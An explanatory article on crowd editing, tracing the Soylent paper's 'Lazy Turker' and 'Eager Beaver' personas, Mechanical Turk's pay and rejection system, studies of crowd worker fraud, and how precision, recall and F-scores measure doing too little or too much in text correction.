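# Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers: Doing Too Little and Too Much in Crowd Editing

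## Paid crowds and open-ended editing

Crowd editing means paying many strangers, recruited online, to correct, shorten or rewrite parts of a text. The Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver are nicknames for workers who spoil the job by doing too little or too much, respectively. The names come from a 2010 paper about Soylent, an experimental add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages of a user's document to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace for very small jobs, and its workers were called Turkers.

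### A market in very small jobs

A microtask is a small, separately paid piece of work that a stranger does online, such as labelling a photograph, transcribing a snatch of speech or answering a survey. On Mechanical Turk, the requester, a person or program, wrote the instructions, set a price and chose how many different workers should do each task. Workers chose tasks from a list, did them in a web browser and submitted the results, which the requester accepted or rejected. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), the usual price was a few cents, and requesters paid nothing until they accepted the work.

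Amazon offered an interface through which software could post tasks and collect the answers, so a program could request human work while it was running, much as it might call a subroutine. Soylent depended on this. Because software collected the answers, a large batch of work could also come back without anyone having read it.

Krista Pawloski began working on the site in 2008 and later helped lead the workers' organization Turkopticon. Pawloski's In These Times article, *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, describes a site where Turkers were anonymous to requesters and to each other, and requesters used pseudonyms. A requester could deny that a worker had done the job and refuse payment without repercussions, and the worker might spend hours disputing it. Pawloski writes as an advocate, but the article supports its point about low pay with a 2016 Pew study, which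 found that more than half of Turkers earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Turkopticon started in 2008 as a student project that let workers rate requesters and warn one another about bad ones.

So payment depended on what the requester could see in the submission, which did not show how long the worker had spent or how careful they had been. A worker who read a paragraph three times and found one mistake sent back the same edit as a worker who glanced at it and fixed the first mistake they saw.

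Amazon built Mechanical Turk for its own use, to hand out work that was hard to automate. According to IEEE Spectrum, it did so well inside the company that Jeff Bezos decided to sell it to others, and the public service opened in 2005. It is named after an eighteenth-century machine that seemed to play chess by itself but had a person hidden inside. Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Amazon's documentation gave a figure of more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, though The Next Web points out that this was never a recent count of active workers.

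Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, as Pawloski confirmed in October. It had stopped taking new customers in July and announced the closure in late August, giving no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. In *‘Losing a piece of my life’*, a report for the technology news site GeekWire on the eve of the closure, Schlosser (2026) found nostalgia and anxiety on the workers' forums. People are still paid for small tasks elsewhere, and The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the firms that now recruit people to train AI models. It also cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, which estimated that as many as 46% of Turkers used AI models to help with their tasks, so by the end a requester could not be sure that the unknown worker had done the work at all.

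### Why editing is harder to check than labelling

Much of the work on the site was labelling, which is easy for a requester to check. If the task is to say whether a photograph shows a cloud, the requester can mix in a few photographs they already know the answer to, and the worker cannot tell which ones they are. Someone who guesses yes or no at random has a one in 1,024 chance of getting ten of these right. The requester can also give the same photograph to five people and take the majority answer, because one worker's "yes" means the same as another's.

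These are closed tasks, with one right answer or a short list of them. Editing is open-ended. Soylent's designers tested their system on texts including a blog post about magazine publishers that said "they are going to have to offer something different". Three workers asked to shorten this might write "they must offer", "they will have to offer" and "they need to offer", all of which are acceptable. Grading against an answer key that listed only one of these would fail the other two workers, and a majority vote over the raw answers would end in a three-way tie.

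The shorter version of the Soylent paper, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2015, says in a footnote that workers' answers on closed tasks can be compared with labelled examples, but that this is less useful for open-ended tasks because they have many correct answers. Comparison still has some use in open-ended editing, since a requester could plant a known spelling mistake in a paragraph and catch a worker who leaves it there. But the planted mistake would not show whether the worker's rewording elsewhere was any good, or whether the worker had also changed a sentence that needed no editing.

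Editing is also harder when workers don't know the author's taste or the subject. One of Soylent's test texts was a draft research paper whose author liked to punctuate with triple dashes, which the workers took for errors. Whether changing them was a correction or a nuisance depends on the author, so an answer key written in advance could not settle it. In another text, a student writing in English as a second language had used "GUI" (graphical user interface) where the plural was needed, and the workers missed the mistake because they did not know what a GUI was.

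Sentences also depend on one another. Labels are independent, so a thousand people can label a thousand photographs without interfering with each other. Kittur (2015), in a preface to the shorter Soylent paper, asks the reader to imagine a hundred workers told to improve anything they find in a manuscript. They would duplicate effort and disagree, and most would lack any view of the whole. Soylent's own tests produced a small example. A technical sentence listed two groups of bits, each followed by its name in brackets. Two workers each shortened one half. One cut the name and kept the description, while the other cut the description and kept the name, so the halves no longer matched. Each cut was reasonable alone, so grading the two workers separately would have missed the problem.

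Someone still has to compare every edit with the original. A careful author can do that, but it takes the time they were paying the crowd to save.

### Soylent and its three functions

Soylent was an attempt to make crowd editing usable despite these problems. Bernstein, Little and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Michigan presented it in the paper *Soylent* in October 2010 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. The add-in put new buttons in Word, each of which started a set of tasks on Mechanical Turk. Its name is a joke about the 1973 film in which the food turns out to be people, since people did the part of Soylent's work that looked automatic.

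Shortn, the first of Soylent's functions, shortens text. The user selects a paragraph or section that is too long and presses the button, and Soylent posts the tasks in the background. When the results arrive, a window shows the original on the left and a proposed revision on the right, with a slider for length. One pass could usually cut a paragraph by 15% to 30%, and repeated passes could cut it by about half. Bernstein and colleagues had in mind researchers with a page limit and a deadline. A paper of eleven and three-quarter pages fits into ten when cut to 85% of its length. The author still decided whether to drop a whole argument.

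Workers write several alternative versions of each wordy passage, and the software chooses among them when the user moves the slider. For a given length limit, Shortn picks one version of each passage, which may be the original, so that the whole text is as long as possible without exceeding the limit. This is a form of the multiple-choice knapsack problem, which can be solved efficiently with a standard method called dynamic programming.

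As a result, moving the slider towards a shorter text can undo an earlier cut. Suppose a 100-character text has 30 fixed characters, a passage A that can be 30 or 18 characters long, and a passage B that can be 40 or 33. With a limit of 95, the best choice is to shorten B, for a total of 93. With a limit of 90, the best choice is to shorten A and restore B, for a total of 88. This relies on workers editing only the passage they are given. If each had been free to edit the whole paragraph, the software could not have distinguished alternative changes from those that belonged together.

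Crowdproof is a proofreader that marks doubtful passages with a dashed purple underline. Clicking on one opens a menu that explains the problem and offers one to five replacements. Word had its own grammar checker at the time, but Bernstein and colleagues complained that it missed blatant errors and gave unhelpful advice such as "Fragment; consider revising." A human reader could explain the problem and suggest a fix.

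The third function, the Human Macro, lets users make requests in their own words. In ordinary word processors, a macro is a small program for a repetitive chore, and the user has to spell out its steps exactly. Here the user fills in a form as if writing a job advertisement, with the request in one half and a preview of what the worker will see in the other. The form suggests adding an example of the text before and after, and lets the user try the request on a single sentence before paying for the rest. In the designers' trials, people asked workers to change a passage from the past tense to the present, find a freely licensed picture to suit a paragraph, replace rough citations with full references, put a list of addresses in a consistent format, and give general advice on a piece of writing. The price per task ranged from 5 cents for the addresses to 40 cents for the references. This is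 the most open-ended of the three functions, since the designers could not know in advance what a user would ask for, let alone what a good answer would look like.

For Shortn, the team paid each worker 8 cents for pointing out wordy passages, 5 cents for rewriting a passage, or 4 cents for judging the rewrites. Shortening an average paragraph cost $1.41, which at those rates comes to about 26 separate submissions. The median times workers spent on each step add up to just under two minutes, while the median wait for workers to take the tasks was 18.5 minutes. Soylent had no record of who the workers were, and its designers warned that authors might not want to expose confidential documents to strangers.

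During the project, the team dealt with 8,809 workers across 2,256 tasks, and by the 2015 version the totals had passed 10,000 workers and 2,500 tasks. The paper does not count how many workers behaved in each way. As a rule of thumb, the designers estimated that roughly 30% of the raw results on open-ended tasks were poor, and they attributed this partly to how widely workers varied in effort.

Bernstein and colleagues described two "personas at the ends of the effort spectrum". The Lazy Turker does only as much work as is needed to get paid. The Eager Beaver tries to help by doing more than was asked, which creates more work for the author. Most workers could fall somewhere in between, and the same person could be at either end on different jobs. In the 2015 version, they added that neither persona is unique to Mechanical Turk, since some people will nearly always do far more than others,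 whether they work for money, love or fame.

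## What the Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver do, and why

### Two edits to one paragraph

Bernstein and colleagues illustrated both personas with a single 97-word paragraph from a website of high-school essays. In it, a student argues that loneliness is a common theme of John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men* but that only the pursuit of dreams runs through all of it. The paragraph has many errors. The student wrote "is must be present" for "it must be present", used "during" where other prepositions belong, joined the last two statements with a comma, and left a letter out of "comradeship".

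The team asked workers to proofread the paragraph. Their example of a Lazy Turker was a worker who put the missing letter into "comradeship", changed nothing else and submitted the job. In the 2015 version, they added that the choice was no surprise, since a browser would have underlined "comradeship" and no other word in the paragraph. The worker could have found that mistake without reading a sentence of the essay, though the edit doesn't show whether they read any of it.

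The example of an Eager Beaver comes from the essay's first sentence, which calls loneliness "the dominant theme" of parts of the story. The team wanted a phrase reworded, and one worker replaced "dominant" with ten adjectives, so that loneliness became "the principal, significant, primary, preeminent, prevailing, foremost, essential, crucial, vital, critical theme". Bernstein and colleagues call the result ungrammatical. The string of adjectives might be grammatical, but an author would still have to pick one and delete the other nine. Several are also poor substitutes, since a theme can be significant or vital without being dominant.

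The two workers were doing different jobs. A request to proofread covers every mistake in the text, but a request to reword a phrase doesn't specify how many versions the author wants, so ten alternatives might even be a good answer. The ten adjectives were a problem partly because the worker had nowhere to put them except in the sentence, whereas Soylent's own proofreader offers authors up to five replacements in a menu.

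"Eager Beaver" is a broad term that would certainly cover a worker who rewrote a whole page when the author wanted only its spelling corrected, but it would also cover one who did much less. The team mention workers who left extra comments in the document or reformatted paragraphs, and in the trials with address lists some added more information than the example called for. The author has to deal with all of these additions and changes. Deleting a comment takes a second, while reformatting can touch every line and make it hard to see what else has changed. Some extra work may also be welcome. A comment that points out a factual mistake could be more useful than all the corrections the author paid for. Whether a change was excessive depends on the request as well as on the quality of the change.

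The Human Macro trials produced a less obvious case of doing too little. In one task, workers had to find a picture to illustrate a paragraph about a boyhood visit to Yosemite, and show that it carried a Creative Commons licence, which allows other people to reuse it. Workers often read as far as the part about the picture, found one and stopped. Bernstein and colleagues blame the two-part prompt, and they note that successful users mentioned the licence in the title of the request. The picture alone was worth much less than half the payment, because it is of little use to an author who can't tell whether they may publish it.

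The team counted these cases as failures of "intention". To pass, a worker had to both understand the prompt and make a good-faith effort, so someone who missed the line about the licence would get the same mark as someone who saw it and didn't bother.

### Showing that the work is done

According to Bernstein and colleagues, both kinds of worker want to signal clearly to the requester that they have done the job. If the request does not make clear what a finished job looks like, the Lazy Turker settles for any signal, and the Eager Beaver sends too many.

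An edit can serve as a signal because the requester can see it but can't see careful reading. If this explanation is right, workers should be reluctant to return any text unchanged, even when it has no mistakes. The team inferred all this from the edits workers returned. They report no interviews with workers about their reasons, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

Workers had good reason to worry about how their work looked. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (Silberman, Irani and Ross, 2010) described Mechanical Turk from the workers' side, based on a year of surveys, interviews and reading the forums. Workers whose work was rejected lost the fee, and their approval rate, the share of their past work that requesters had accepted, went down. Requesters used this rate to screen workers, especially for better-paid jobs. Requesters who hired hundreds of people at once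 could not read everything, so they often used software to judge the work, and rejected workers got a generic reason or none. Workers also could not look up how often a requester rejected work.

A rejection could easily do a worker more harm than the loss of a five-cent fee. In *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?* (2011), Eickhoff and de Vries mention that the default setting admitted only workers with an approval rate of 95%. If a worker has done 100 jobs and had 95 accepted, one more rejection lowers the rate to about 94.1%, and the worker then needs 19 acceptances in a row to get back to 95%. Until then, the worker can't take any task that uses the default setting.

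### A simple model of effort and rejection

A small model shows how fear of rejection can produce either behaviour. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a worker makes *n* visible changes to a paragraph. The pay is *w*, each change costs the worker *c* in time, and a rejection does harm worth *L* to their approval rate. Let *p(n)* be the chance of acceptance as the worker sees it. The worker can then expect to gain

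*p(n)* × *w* − (1 − *p(n)*) × *L* − *c* × *n*

A worker gains *w* + *L* from being accepted rather than rejected, because they get the fee and avoid the harm. One more change is therefore worth making if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than *c* / (*w* + *L*).

Now suppose the pay is 10 cents, the harm from a rejection is 10 cents, and each change costs half a cent. Two workers, Ana and Ben, both believe that an unchanged paragraph has an 80% chance of rejection. Ana thinks the requester only checks whether something has changed, so she believes one change cuts the risk to 10% and further changes make no difference. Her first change is worth 14 cents and her second nothing, so she makes one and expects to gain 7.5 cents.

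Ben thinks the requester judges diligence by the amount of red on the page. In his view, each change removes a quarter of the remaining risk, which falls from 80% to 60%, then to 45%, and so on. His eighth change is worth slightly more than half a cent and his ninth would be worth less, so he stops at eight and expects to gain about 4.4 cents.

Ana and Ben have the same pay, costs and fear of rejection. They differ only in what they think the requester wants. If a harsher requester raises the harm from a rejection to 30 cents, Ana takes no more care and still makes one change, while Ben now makes ten and adds more clutter.

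Neither the Lazy Turker nor the Eager Beaver has to consider whether a change is needed, because neither thinks the requester can tell. If they expected the requester to reject unnecessary changes as well, they would do best to stop after fixing the real mistakes, because further changes would make acceptance less likely.

The effort each change took helps to explain which ones the two workers made in the *Of Mice and Men* examples. Finding a mistake usually takes longer than correcting it. The browser had already flagged "comradeship", but the Lazy Turker would have had to read the sentence to find "is must be present". The Eager Beaver's nine extra synonyms for "dominant" were also easy to think of, at least with a thesaurus.

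Some evidence from another kind of task suggests that effort matters in this way. Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, asked 1,000 paid workers to give the title, a description and keywords for each of two tasks they had recently completed. Unreliable workers gave fewer acceptable answers as the questions demanded more of them, and titles were the easiest to get right. Everyone answered in the same order, though, so tiredness may account for part of the difference.

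The model leaves out the wish to be helpful, which Bernstein and colleagues describe as the Eager Beaver's motive. A worker who enjoys being useful might make eight changes without fearing rejection. Silberman and colleagues found that some workers knowingly submitted poor work to save time, but that workers generally seemed to care more about what was "fair" and "reasonable" than about earning as much as possible at the requester's expense. A worker who cares about fairness might feel that changing one letter is too little for the money and add something extra. The submitted text would not show whether the worker acted from fear, kindness or a sense of fairness.

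### Good enough answers

Survey researchers had described something close to the Lazy Turker long before Mechanical Turk existed. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, Krosnick (1991) proposed that some people give a satisfactory answer to a survey question when the best answer would take a lot of thought. This is satisficing, Herbert Simon's 1950s term for choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best.

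Krosnick distinguished between people who do an incomplete or biased job of searching their memory or weighing what they find, and people who answer without doing either. Suppose a survey asks whether the government spends too little on roads. One person thinks of the pothole they hit that morning and says yes. Another ticks the middle box without thinking about roads.

A lazy proofreader may search only part of the text, stopping after correcting the first mistake, or not search at all and just correct whatever the browser has underlined. Survey respondents giving an opinion can usually decide for themselves when an answer is good enough, but a Turker has to guess what a stranger will pay for, and a vague request makes that harder.

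The ten adjectives suggest that an Eager Beaver can be a satisficer, despite seeming to be the opposite. The hard part of rewording a phrase is choosing the word that fits. By listing ten, the worker typed more than necessary and left that choice to the author. So an Eager Beaver may save effort on judgement even while producing more. Bernstein and colleagues do not make this argument, and it fits some of their other examples less well. Reformatting a paragraph, for instance, takes effort and does not spare the worker any decision about its wording.

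### Fraud, lack of skill and accidents

A worker who satisfices still does part of the job, but some workers did none of it. Eickhoff and de Vries collected the usual tricks from earlier research, online discussions and their own tasks. On multiple-choice questions, cheats ticked every box, no boxes or random ones. In text fields, they pasted the same string of words repeatedly. When the researchers sent workers to an outside web page that issued a code on completion, some made up a code, reused an old one, or submitted several empty tasks and complained that no code had appeared.

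Other tricks were harder to catch. A worker judging whether web pages were relevant to a search could call every page irrelevant and be right most of the time. A worker could also open a second account as a requester, post a batch of cheap tasks and complete them all, raising their approval rate for little more than Amazon's commission.

The correction to "comradeship" is more useful than a pasted string of words, which does none of the job. The correction is right, so an author can keep it and look for someone to do the rest.

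Gadiraju and colleagues tried to sort workers along these lines. Their survey paid 20 cents and had 34 questions, including two simple attention checks. Of the 1,000 workers, 432 failed at least one check. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 gave faultless answers throughout. Five experts then classified the other 665 of the 1,000 workers by what they had done wrong, and put some of them into two groups.

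"Fast deceivers" typed gibberish or pasted the survey's title into unrelated answers. "Smart deceivers" tried harder to get past automatic checks, for example by entering "one, two, three" where the survey asked for keywords. "Rule breakers" gave real answers but did not fully follow the instructions, for example by listing fewer than the five keywords requested. The experts also found a few workers who were ineligible, and some who gave good answers but failed an attention check.

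Rule breakers, who do only part of what the instructions ask, are the closest match to the Lazy Turker. In this survey, they made up about 65% of the workers who passed the attention checks but gave flawed answers. Among workers who failed a check, nearly 60% were fast deceivers.

None of the five groups did too much. The survey asked for at least five keywords, so a worker who gave fifteen had followed the instructions, and nobody had to clean up afterwards. When workers add extra words to an author's document, someone does have to clean up. This difference may be one reason why research on dishonest crowd work covers Lazy Turkers extensively but Eager Beavers very little.

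The study's title calls the behaviour malicious, but Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what a worker intended from the response alone. Someone who gave three keywords may not have been able to think of more.

Lack of skill causes the same difficulty in editing, as with the workers who left "GUI" in the singular. Someone who has never learned that a comma can't join two sentences will leave the end of the *Of Mice and Men* paragraph unchanged and believe they have finished. Better pay or a clearer request might get more out of a worker who stopped early, but it would do little for this one, who needs a lesson in punctuation or an easier task.

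Workers also introduce errors by accident. When proofreading paragraphs about *Of Mice and Men*, they cut its title to *Of Mice*, replaced grammatical mistakes with new ones, and changed the text to call the novel a movie. Bernstein and colleagues treat these errors separately from the two personas, because a worker can make them while putting reasonable effort into the right job. They add that such errors compound if the next worker starts from the damaged text. A second proofreader who receives a paragraph about a movie called *Of Mice* has no reason to suspect that it was originally about the novel *Of Mice and Men*.

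The movie is a borderline case that could come from an Eager Beaver, a lack of knowledge or both. There are films of the book, so the worker may have known only a film and thought they were correcting a mistake. If so, they were trying to help but went beyond proofreading, and they got it wrong because they did not know about the book.

### Is "lazy" the right word?

One objection to the name "Lazy Turker" is that it blames workers for the effects of low pay and vague requests. People who are paid by the piece have good reason to stop once their work is good enough to be accepted. Soylent's proofreader paid 8 cents for a correction, which covers about 40 seconds of work at the US federal minimum wage. An average reader needs about 24 seconds just to read the *Of Mice and Men* paragraph once. The paper doesn't give the price for that test, but at 8 cents, a worker who carefully corrected the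 whole paragraph would have earned less than the minimum wage.

Findings by Silberman and colleagues support the objection, though they were not writing about Soylent. In a February 2009 survey of 878 Turkers, 91% mentioned money as a reason for doing the work, and only 42% said they did it to pass the time. Requesters who posted faulty tasks or poor instructions often rejected the bad answers they got, which lowered the workers' approval rates. One worker described being asked to find an item for sale on Amazon from a child's crayon drawing. The worker wanted a way to return such tasks as defective, so that the requester's reputation would suffer instead of the worker's.

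In defence of the name, Bernstein and colleagues introduced the Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver as personas, which designers use to think about how people might behave, and they blamed the missing guidelines for the problem. In the 2015 version, they also warned against treating people as "a new kind of abstracted API call", as if they were software that another program can call on. They wanted designers to involve workers in developing these systems.

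They don't always keep to this. Elsewhere they write that Lazy Turkers "will always choose the easiest error to fix", which sounds like a claim about a type of person. The team consider the two behaviours equally problematic, but "Eager Beaver" is an affectionate nickname for a worker who gives the author extra trouble, while "Lazy Turker" is an insult.

The survey by Gadiraju and colleagues suggests that the same person can easily be thorough at one moment and not at the next, so "lazy" is a better description of particular answers than of people. They looked at workers who began with acceptable answers and noted where the first unacceptable one came. Among those who had passed the attention checks, nearly 60% slipped at the fourth open-ended answer. By then the survey had asked for the title, description and keywords of one task and was starting on the same questions for another. These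 workers had just shown that they could follow the instructions, but they seem to have had enough.

### Eager Beavers on Wikipedia

In the 2015 version, Bernstein and colleagues used Wikipedia to show that the personas exist outside Mechanical Turk. They wrote, without giving figures, that Wikipedia has many Eager Beaver editors, who try hard but introduce errors and often have their edits undone.

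Many well-meaning people make poor edits to Wikipedia. In *Kids these days* (2012), Aaron Halfaker described how he and Wikimedia Foundation staff judged by hand the first few edits of 2,100 newcomers from different years. About 80% of the newcomers meant no harm, but only about 40% left something valuable in their first session. Those who meant well but did poorly typically formatted their edits badly or left out references. An editor who adds a fact without a reference has done too little, which is closer to the Lazy Turker than to the Eager Beaver.

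Reverts are also a poor measure of which editors do too much. Halfaker found that the quality of newcomers had not fallen substantially since 2006, yet other editors were reverting or deleting good newcomers' work at a higher rate. If that is right, the increase must have come at least partly from the editors doing the reverting or the rules they applied. An editor whose work is often reverted may be an Eager Beaver, or may have joined when other editors were stricter.

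A more basic weakness of the comparison is that an Eager Beaver goes beyond a request, and on Wikipedia there usually isn't one. Anyone may change almost any article in whatever way they think improves it, so it is hard to say when an editor has done more than they were supposed to. The claim that Wikipedia has many Eager Beavers is therefore plausible only if the term is used loosely for keen people who make work for others. But because Wikipedia's volunteers are unpaid, such people do show that eagerness can arise without the fear of losing a fee.

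## How often each behaviour was observed

Bernstein and colleagues did not count Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers separately in either the 2010 or the 2015 version of their paper. They estimated that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks are poor, and called this the 30% rule. The estimate covers poor results of every kind, including slips by careful workers and mistakes by people who didn't know the subject. Other studies of crowd editing measured how much workers changed, which is a closer measure of the two behaviours.

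### What the 30% rule rests on

The team based the rule on dozens of experiments they ran on Mechanical Turk over about a year. They then compared it with test runs of Soylent's three functions, judging the results themselves.

| Function | What the team counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortn | Ungrammatical suggestions for shortening | 37 of 126 (29%) |
| Crowdproof | Ungrammatical suggestions for corrections | 28 of 62 (45%) |
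| Human Macro | Results with any flaw | 29.2% |
| Human Macro | Results that failed on intention (request misunderstood, or no good-faith effort) | 12% |

These are shares of results, so they don't show how many workers were at fault. If ten workers do ten jobs each and 30 of the results are poor, three workers may have done every job badly, or all ten may have done three jobs badly. A requester would want to know which, because banning three workers is easy, but banning all ten would leave nobody to do the work.

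The proofreading figure of 45% is well above 30%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 62 suggestions. Part of the reason may be that the team counted each different correction once, however many workers sent it. Workers who get a correction right often write the same thing, while mistakes vary. If three of five workers write "allow people to" and the other two make different mistakes, 40% of the submissions are wrong, but 67% of the different versions are. The 45% therefore probably overstates how often a worker's correction was ungrammatical.

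The figure for Shortn probably leaves out duplicates too. The team paid an average of 48 cents per paragraph for rewrites costing 5 cents each, or about 230 rewrites for the 24 paragraphs in Shortn's five test texts. They judged only 126 suggestions. On the other hand, they counted only grammatical errors. Cutting "In this paper we argue that" from the introduction to a research paper would not have counted, because the sentence stays grammatical, though the team thought such a cut could be inappropriate. The share of poor suggestions would have been higher if they had also counted cuts that spoiled the style or changed the meaning.

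For the Human Macro, the team collected 15 requests, three for each of five tasks, and asked five workers to carry out each one. The share of flawless results for each request ranged from 20% to 100%. All three requests for advice on a piece of writing scored 100%, even though one comment began "This paragraph needs an objective I feel like", so it is unclear what would have counted as a flaw. The other four tasks averaged about 66%.

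The hardest task was changing a passage from past to present tense. Every worker understood it, but on average only 40% of the results were flawless. The 30% figure is therefore a reasonable summary of the team's experience, but an author could not rely on it for a particular job.

### Why these figures don't measure effort

A count of ungrammatical suggestions would class the Lazy Turker who corrected only "comradeship" as a good worker, because that suggestion was grammatical. It would do the same for an Eager Beaver who rewrote a whole paragraph in faultless English without being asked. Some workers in the tense task changed every verb but one, and their results still counted as flawed.

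Proofreading is where the team came closest to counting the effects of laziness. Soylent fixed 29 of the 33 errors that workers had flagged. The other four (12%) were all in patches that contained at least one more error, and Bernstein and colleagues blamed Lazy Turkers for fixing "only the most noticeable problem". The 12% is a share of errors, not of workers, and it reflects the corrections that won a vote among other workers. Laziness is also not the only possible explanation, because someone who has just fixed the obvious mistake in a sentence can easily overlook a smaller one.

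The paper gives even less data on Eager Beavers. It doesn't report how often workers added too much information to the address lists, but its figures suggest an upper limit. For the three versions of that request, 0%, 2% and 23% of the results passed on intention but still had a flaw, an average of about 8%. Some of those flaws were missing capital letters. So if the team counted extra information as a flaw and not as a failure to understand the request, Eager Beavers spoiled fewer than one in ten of the results for this task.

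### Precision and recall

A requester needs to know both precision and recall to tell the two behaviours apart. Precision is the share of a worker's changes that were needed, and recall is the share of the needed changes that the worker made. Errors of omission, such as leaving a spelling mistake, lower recall, while errors of commission, such as replacing a good word with a bad one, lower precision.

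Suppose a paragraph has ten errors. A lazy editor makes one change, which corrects one of them. An eager editor makes 30 changes, of which eight correct errors and 22 are unnecessary or wrong.

| | Lazy editor | Eager editor |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 1 | 30 |
| Errors corrected | 1 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 9 | 2 |
| Unneeded changes | 0 | 22 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.80 |
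| F1 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| F0.5 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The last two rows combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number, using the formula

F = (1 + *β*²) × *P* × *R* / (*β*² × *P* + *R*)

The requester chooses *β* according to how much recall matters. F1 sets *β* to 1, which makes an unneeded change as bad as a missed error, and the eager editor scores much higher. F0.5 sets *β* to 0.5, which makes an unneeded change as bad as four missed errors, and the lazy editor scores slightly higher. In this example, the two editors tie when an unneeded change is as bad as about 3.2 missed errors.

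The requester can't calculate what that number should be. A job applicant who fears losing an interview over one misspelling might gladly sort through 22 unneeded changes to get eight errors corrected, but a poet would probably prefer the lazy editor.

Researchers who build automatic grammar checkers usually choose F0.5. According to *Collecting fluency corrections for spoken learner English* (Caines, Flint and Buttery, 2017), such systems prioritise precision so that users don't see false corrections. This makes sense for language learners, who may not be able to tell when a correction is wrong. It also means that F0.5 penalises a system fairly lightly for behaving like a Lazy Turker.

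These scores have other weaknesses as measures of doing too much. Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016), in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, repeat two complaints about a widely used version of F0.5. It gives zero both to a program that changes nothing and to one that makes only wrong corrections, though an author would much rather have the text back untouched. It can also count the deletion of a long phrase as a single edit, so it penalises a large cut no more than a small one. Similarly, the Eager Beaver's ten adjectives could count as one replacement or as ten separate changes.

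A more serious problem is that precision and recall require an answer key, and good editors disagree about what belongs in it. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) contains four human corrections of each of 1,511 sentences written by learners of English. The corrections averaged only 63 out of 100 when each was scored against the other three with the same version of F0.5. The workers had passed a test, so much of the shortfall probably came from their choosing different good corrections.

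Heavier rewriting leaves more room for such differences. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) compared automatic scores with human ratings and found that traditional scores were relatively poor measures of quality for fluent corrections with many edits. A worker who rewrote a clumsy sentence well could therefore get the same score as an Eager Beaver.

### Minimal and fluency edits

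Whether a change was needed depends partly on what the correction is for. Sakaguchi and colleagues distinguish minimal edits, which make a sentence grammatical with as few changes as possible, from fluency edits, which make it sound as if a native speaker had written it. In one of their examples, "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance", a minimal edit changes "shorten" to "shortened", while a fluency edit also replaces "scope" with "perspective" and "our distance" with "the distance between us".

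Whether an editor looks lazy or eager can depend on what the author wants. If the author wants only correct grammar, the minimal editor made the one needed change, and two of the fluency editor's three changes were unneeded. If the author wants natural English, the fluency editor made all three needed changes, and the minimal editor missed two.

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested both kinds of editing on 1,312 sentences from student essays. They hired 14 workers on Mechanical Turk, who all had an approval rate of at least 95% and had passed a five-sentence trial. Three experts, who also co-wrote the paper, did the same work. Each group produced two sets of minimal edits and two sets of fluency edits, for which the instructions allowed whatever changes were necessary.

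The researchers measured the amount of editing by counting the insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves needed to turn the original sentence into the corrected one. For minimal edits, experts and crowd workers both averaged about two changes per sentence. For fluency edits, experts averaged about four and crowd workers about seven, although the two groups changed roughly the same number of sentences.

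Some of the crowd's fluency edits went too far. One essay sentence said that some families may feel hurt when they learn of a genetic disorder running in the family. A crowd worker changed this to relatives who were concerned about "this news of familial genetic defectiveness", which is more pompous than anything the student wrote. A crowd worker making minimal edits to the same sentence did too little, removing two commas but leaving "such genetic disorder" without its "a".

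The crowd workers also disagreed with one another more than the experts did. Two experts gave identical fluency edits for 15.3% of the sentences, compared with 5.9% for two crowd workers. Turning one crowd worker's fluency edit into another's took ten changes on average, more than the seven between the original sentence and a typical crowd worker's edit.

This is the best evidence in these studies that crowd editors tend to do too much, because both groups had the same instructions and the experts made about three fewer changes per sentence. But it doesn't show that the extra changes did harm. When other crowd workers ranked the versions of 300 sentences by how grammatical they were and how well they kept the original meaning, the fluency edits by experts and by crowd workers tied for first, ahead of all the minimal edits. The judges had not written the sentences, though, and an author might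 care more about keeping their own words.

The comparison has other limits. With only fourteen workers, one or two keen rewriters could raise the average. The experts had designed the study and checked that one another's corrections preserved the meaning, which may have made them more restrained than an ordinary proofreader. The request was to make whatever changes were necessary, so it is hard to say that anyone went beyond it.

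### Mistakes that editors left alone

Napoles and colleagues gave the workers in the *JFLEG* study stricter instructions, telling them to make each sentence sound natural but to keep as much of the original as possible. Fifty workers in the United States passed the qualifying test, and together they changed 86% of the sentences.

Two of the researchers then examined a random sample of 100 sentences with their corrections. Only 4% of the corrected sentences still had a mistake in spelling or capitalization, and 10% had some other grammatical error, but 23% still sounded awkward. Workers had made at least one minimal edit, such as changing a tense, in 69% of the corrections, but a fluency edit, such as reordering a clause, in only 25%. Even among the sentences that originally sounded awkward, only 38% got a fluency edit.

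This looks like a mild case of the Lazy Turker's preference for easy fixes. Workers also tended to rate a sentence as harder to correct when they changed more of it, which fits that reading. But the instructions required edits to be "conservative", so a worker who left an awkward phrase alone may have been following them. Awkwardness is also a matter of taste, as the researchers acknowledged when they mentioned differences between dialects.

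Caines and colleagues gave workers more freedom to choose what to correct. They recruited 120 people through Prolific, another site for paid online tasks, to correct transcripts of learners speaking English about business. Each worker had to correct 16 passages and two short test sentences for £1. The instructions asked for as many changes as necessary. Workers could skip a passage they could not understand and get another, but skipped passages did not count towards the total.

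Workers skipped about 2.4 passages for every correction the researchers kept. The ratio was 5.8 to one for the weakest speakers and 1.5 to one for speakers at the second-highest level. A worker who wanted to finish quickly had good reason to skip hard passages, because easy ones paid just as much. The researchers described the workers as "tentative" and proposed limiting skipping in future.

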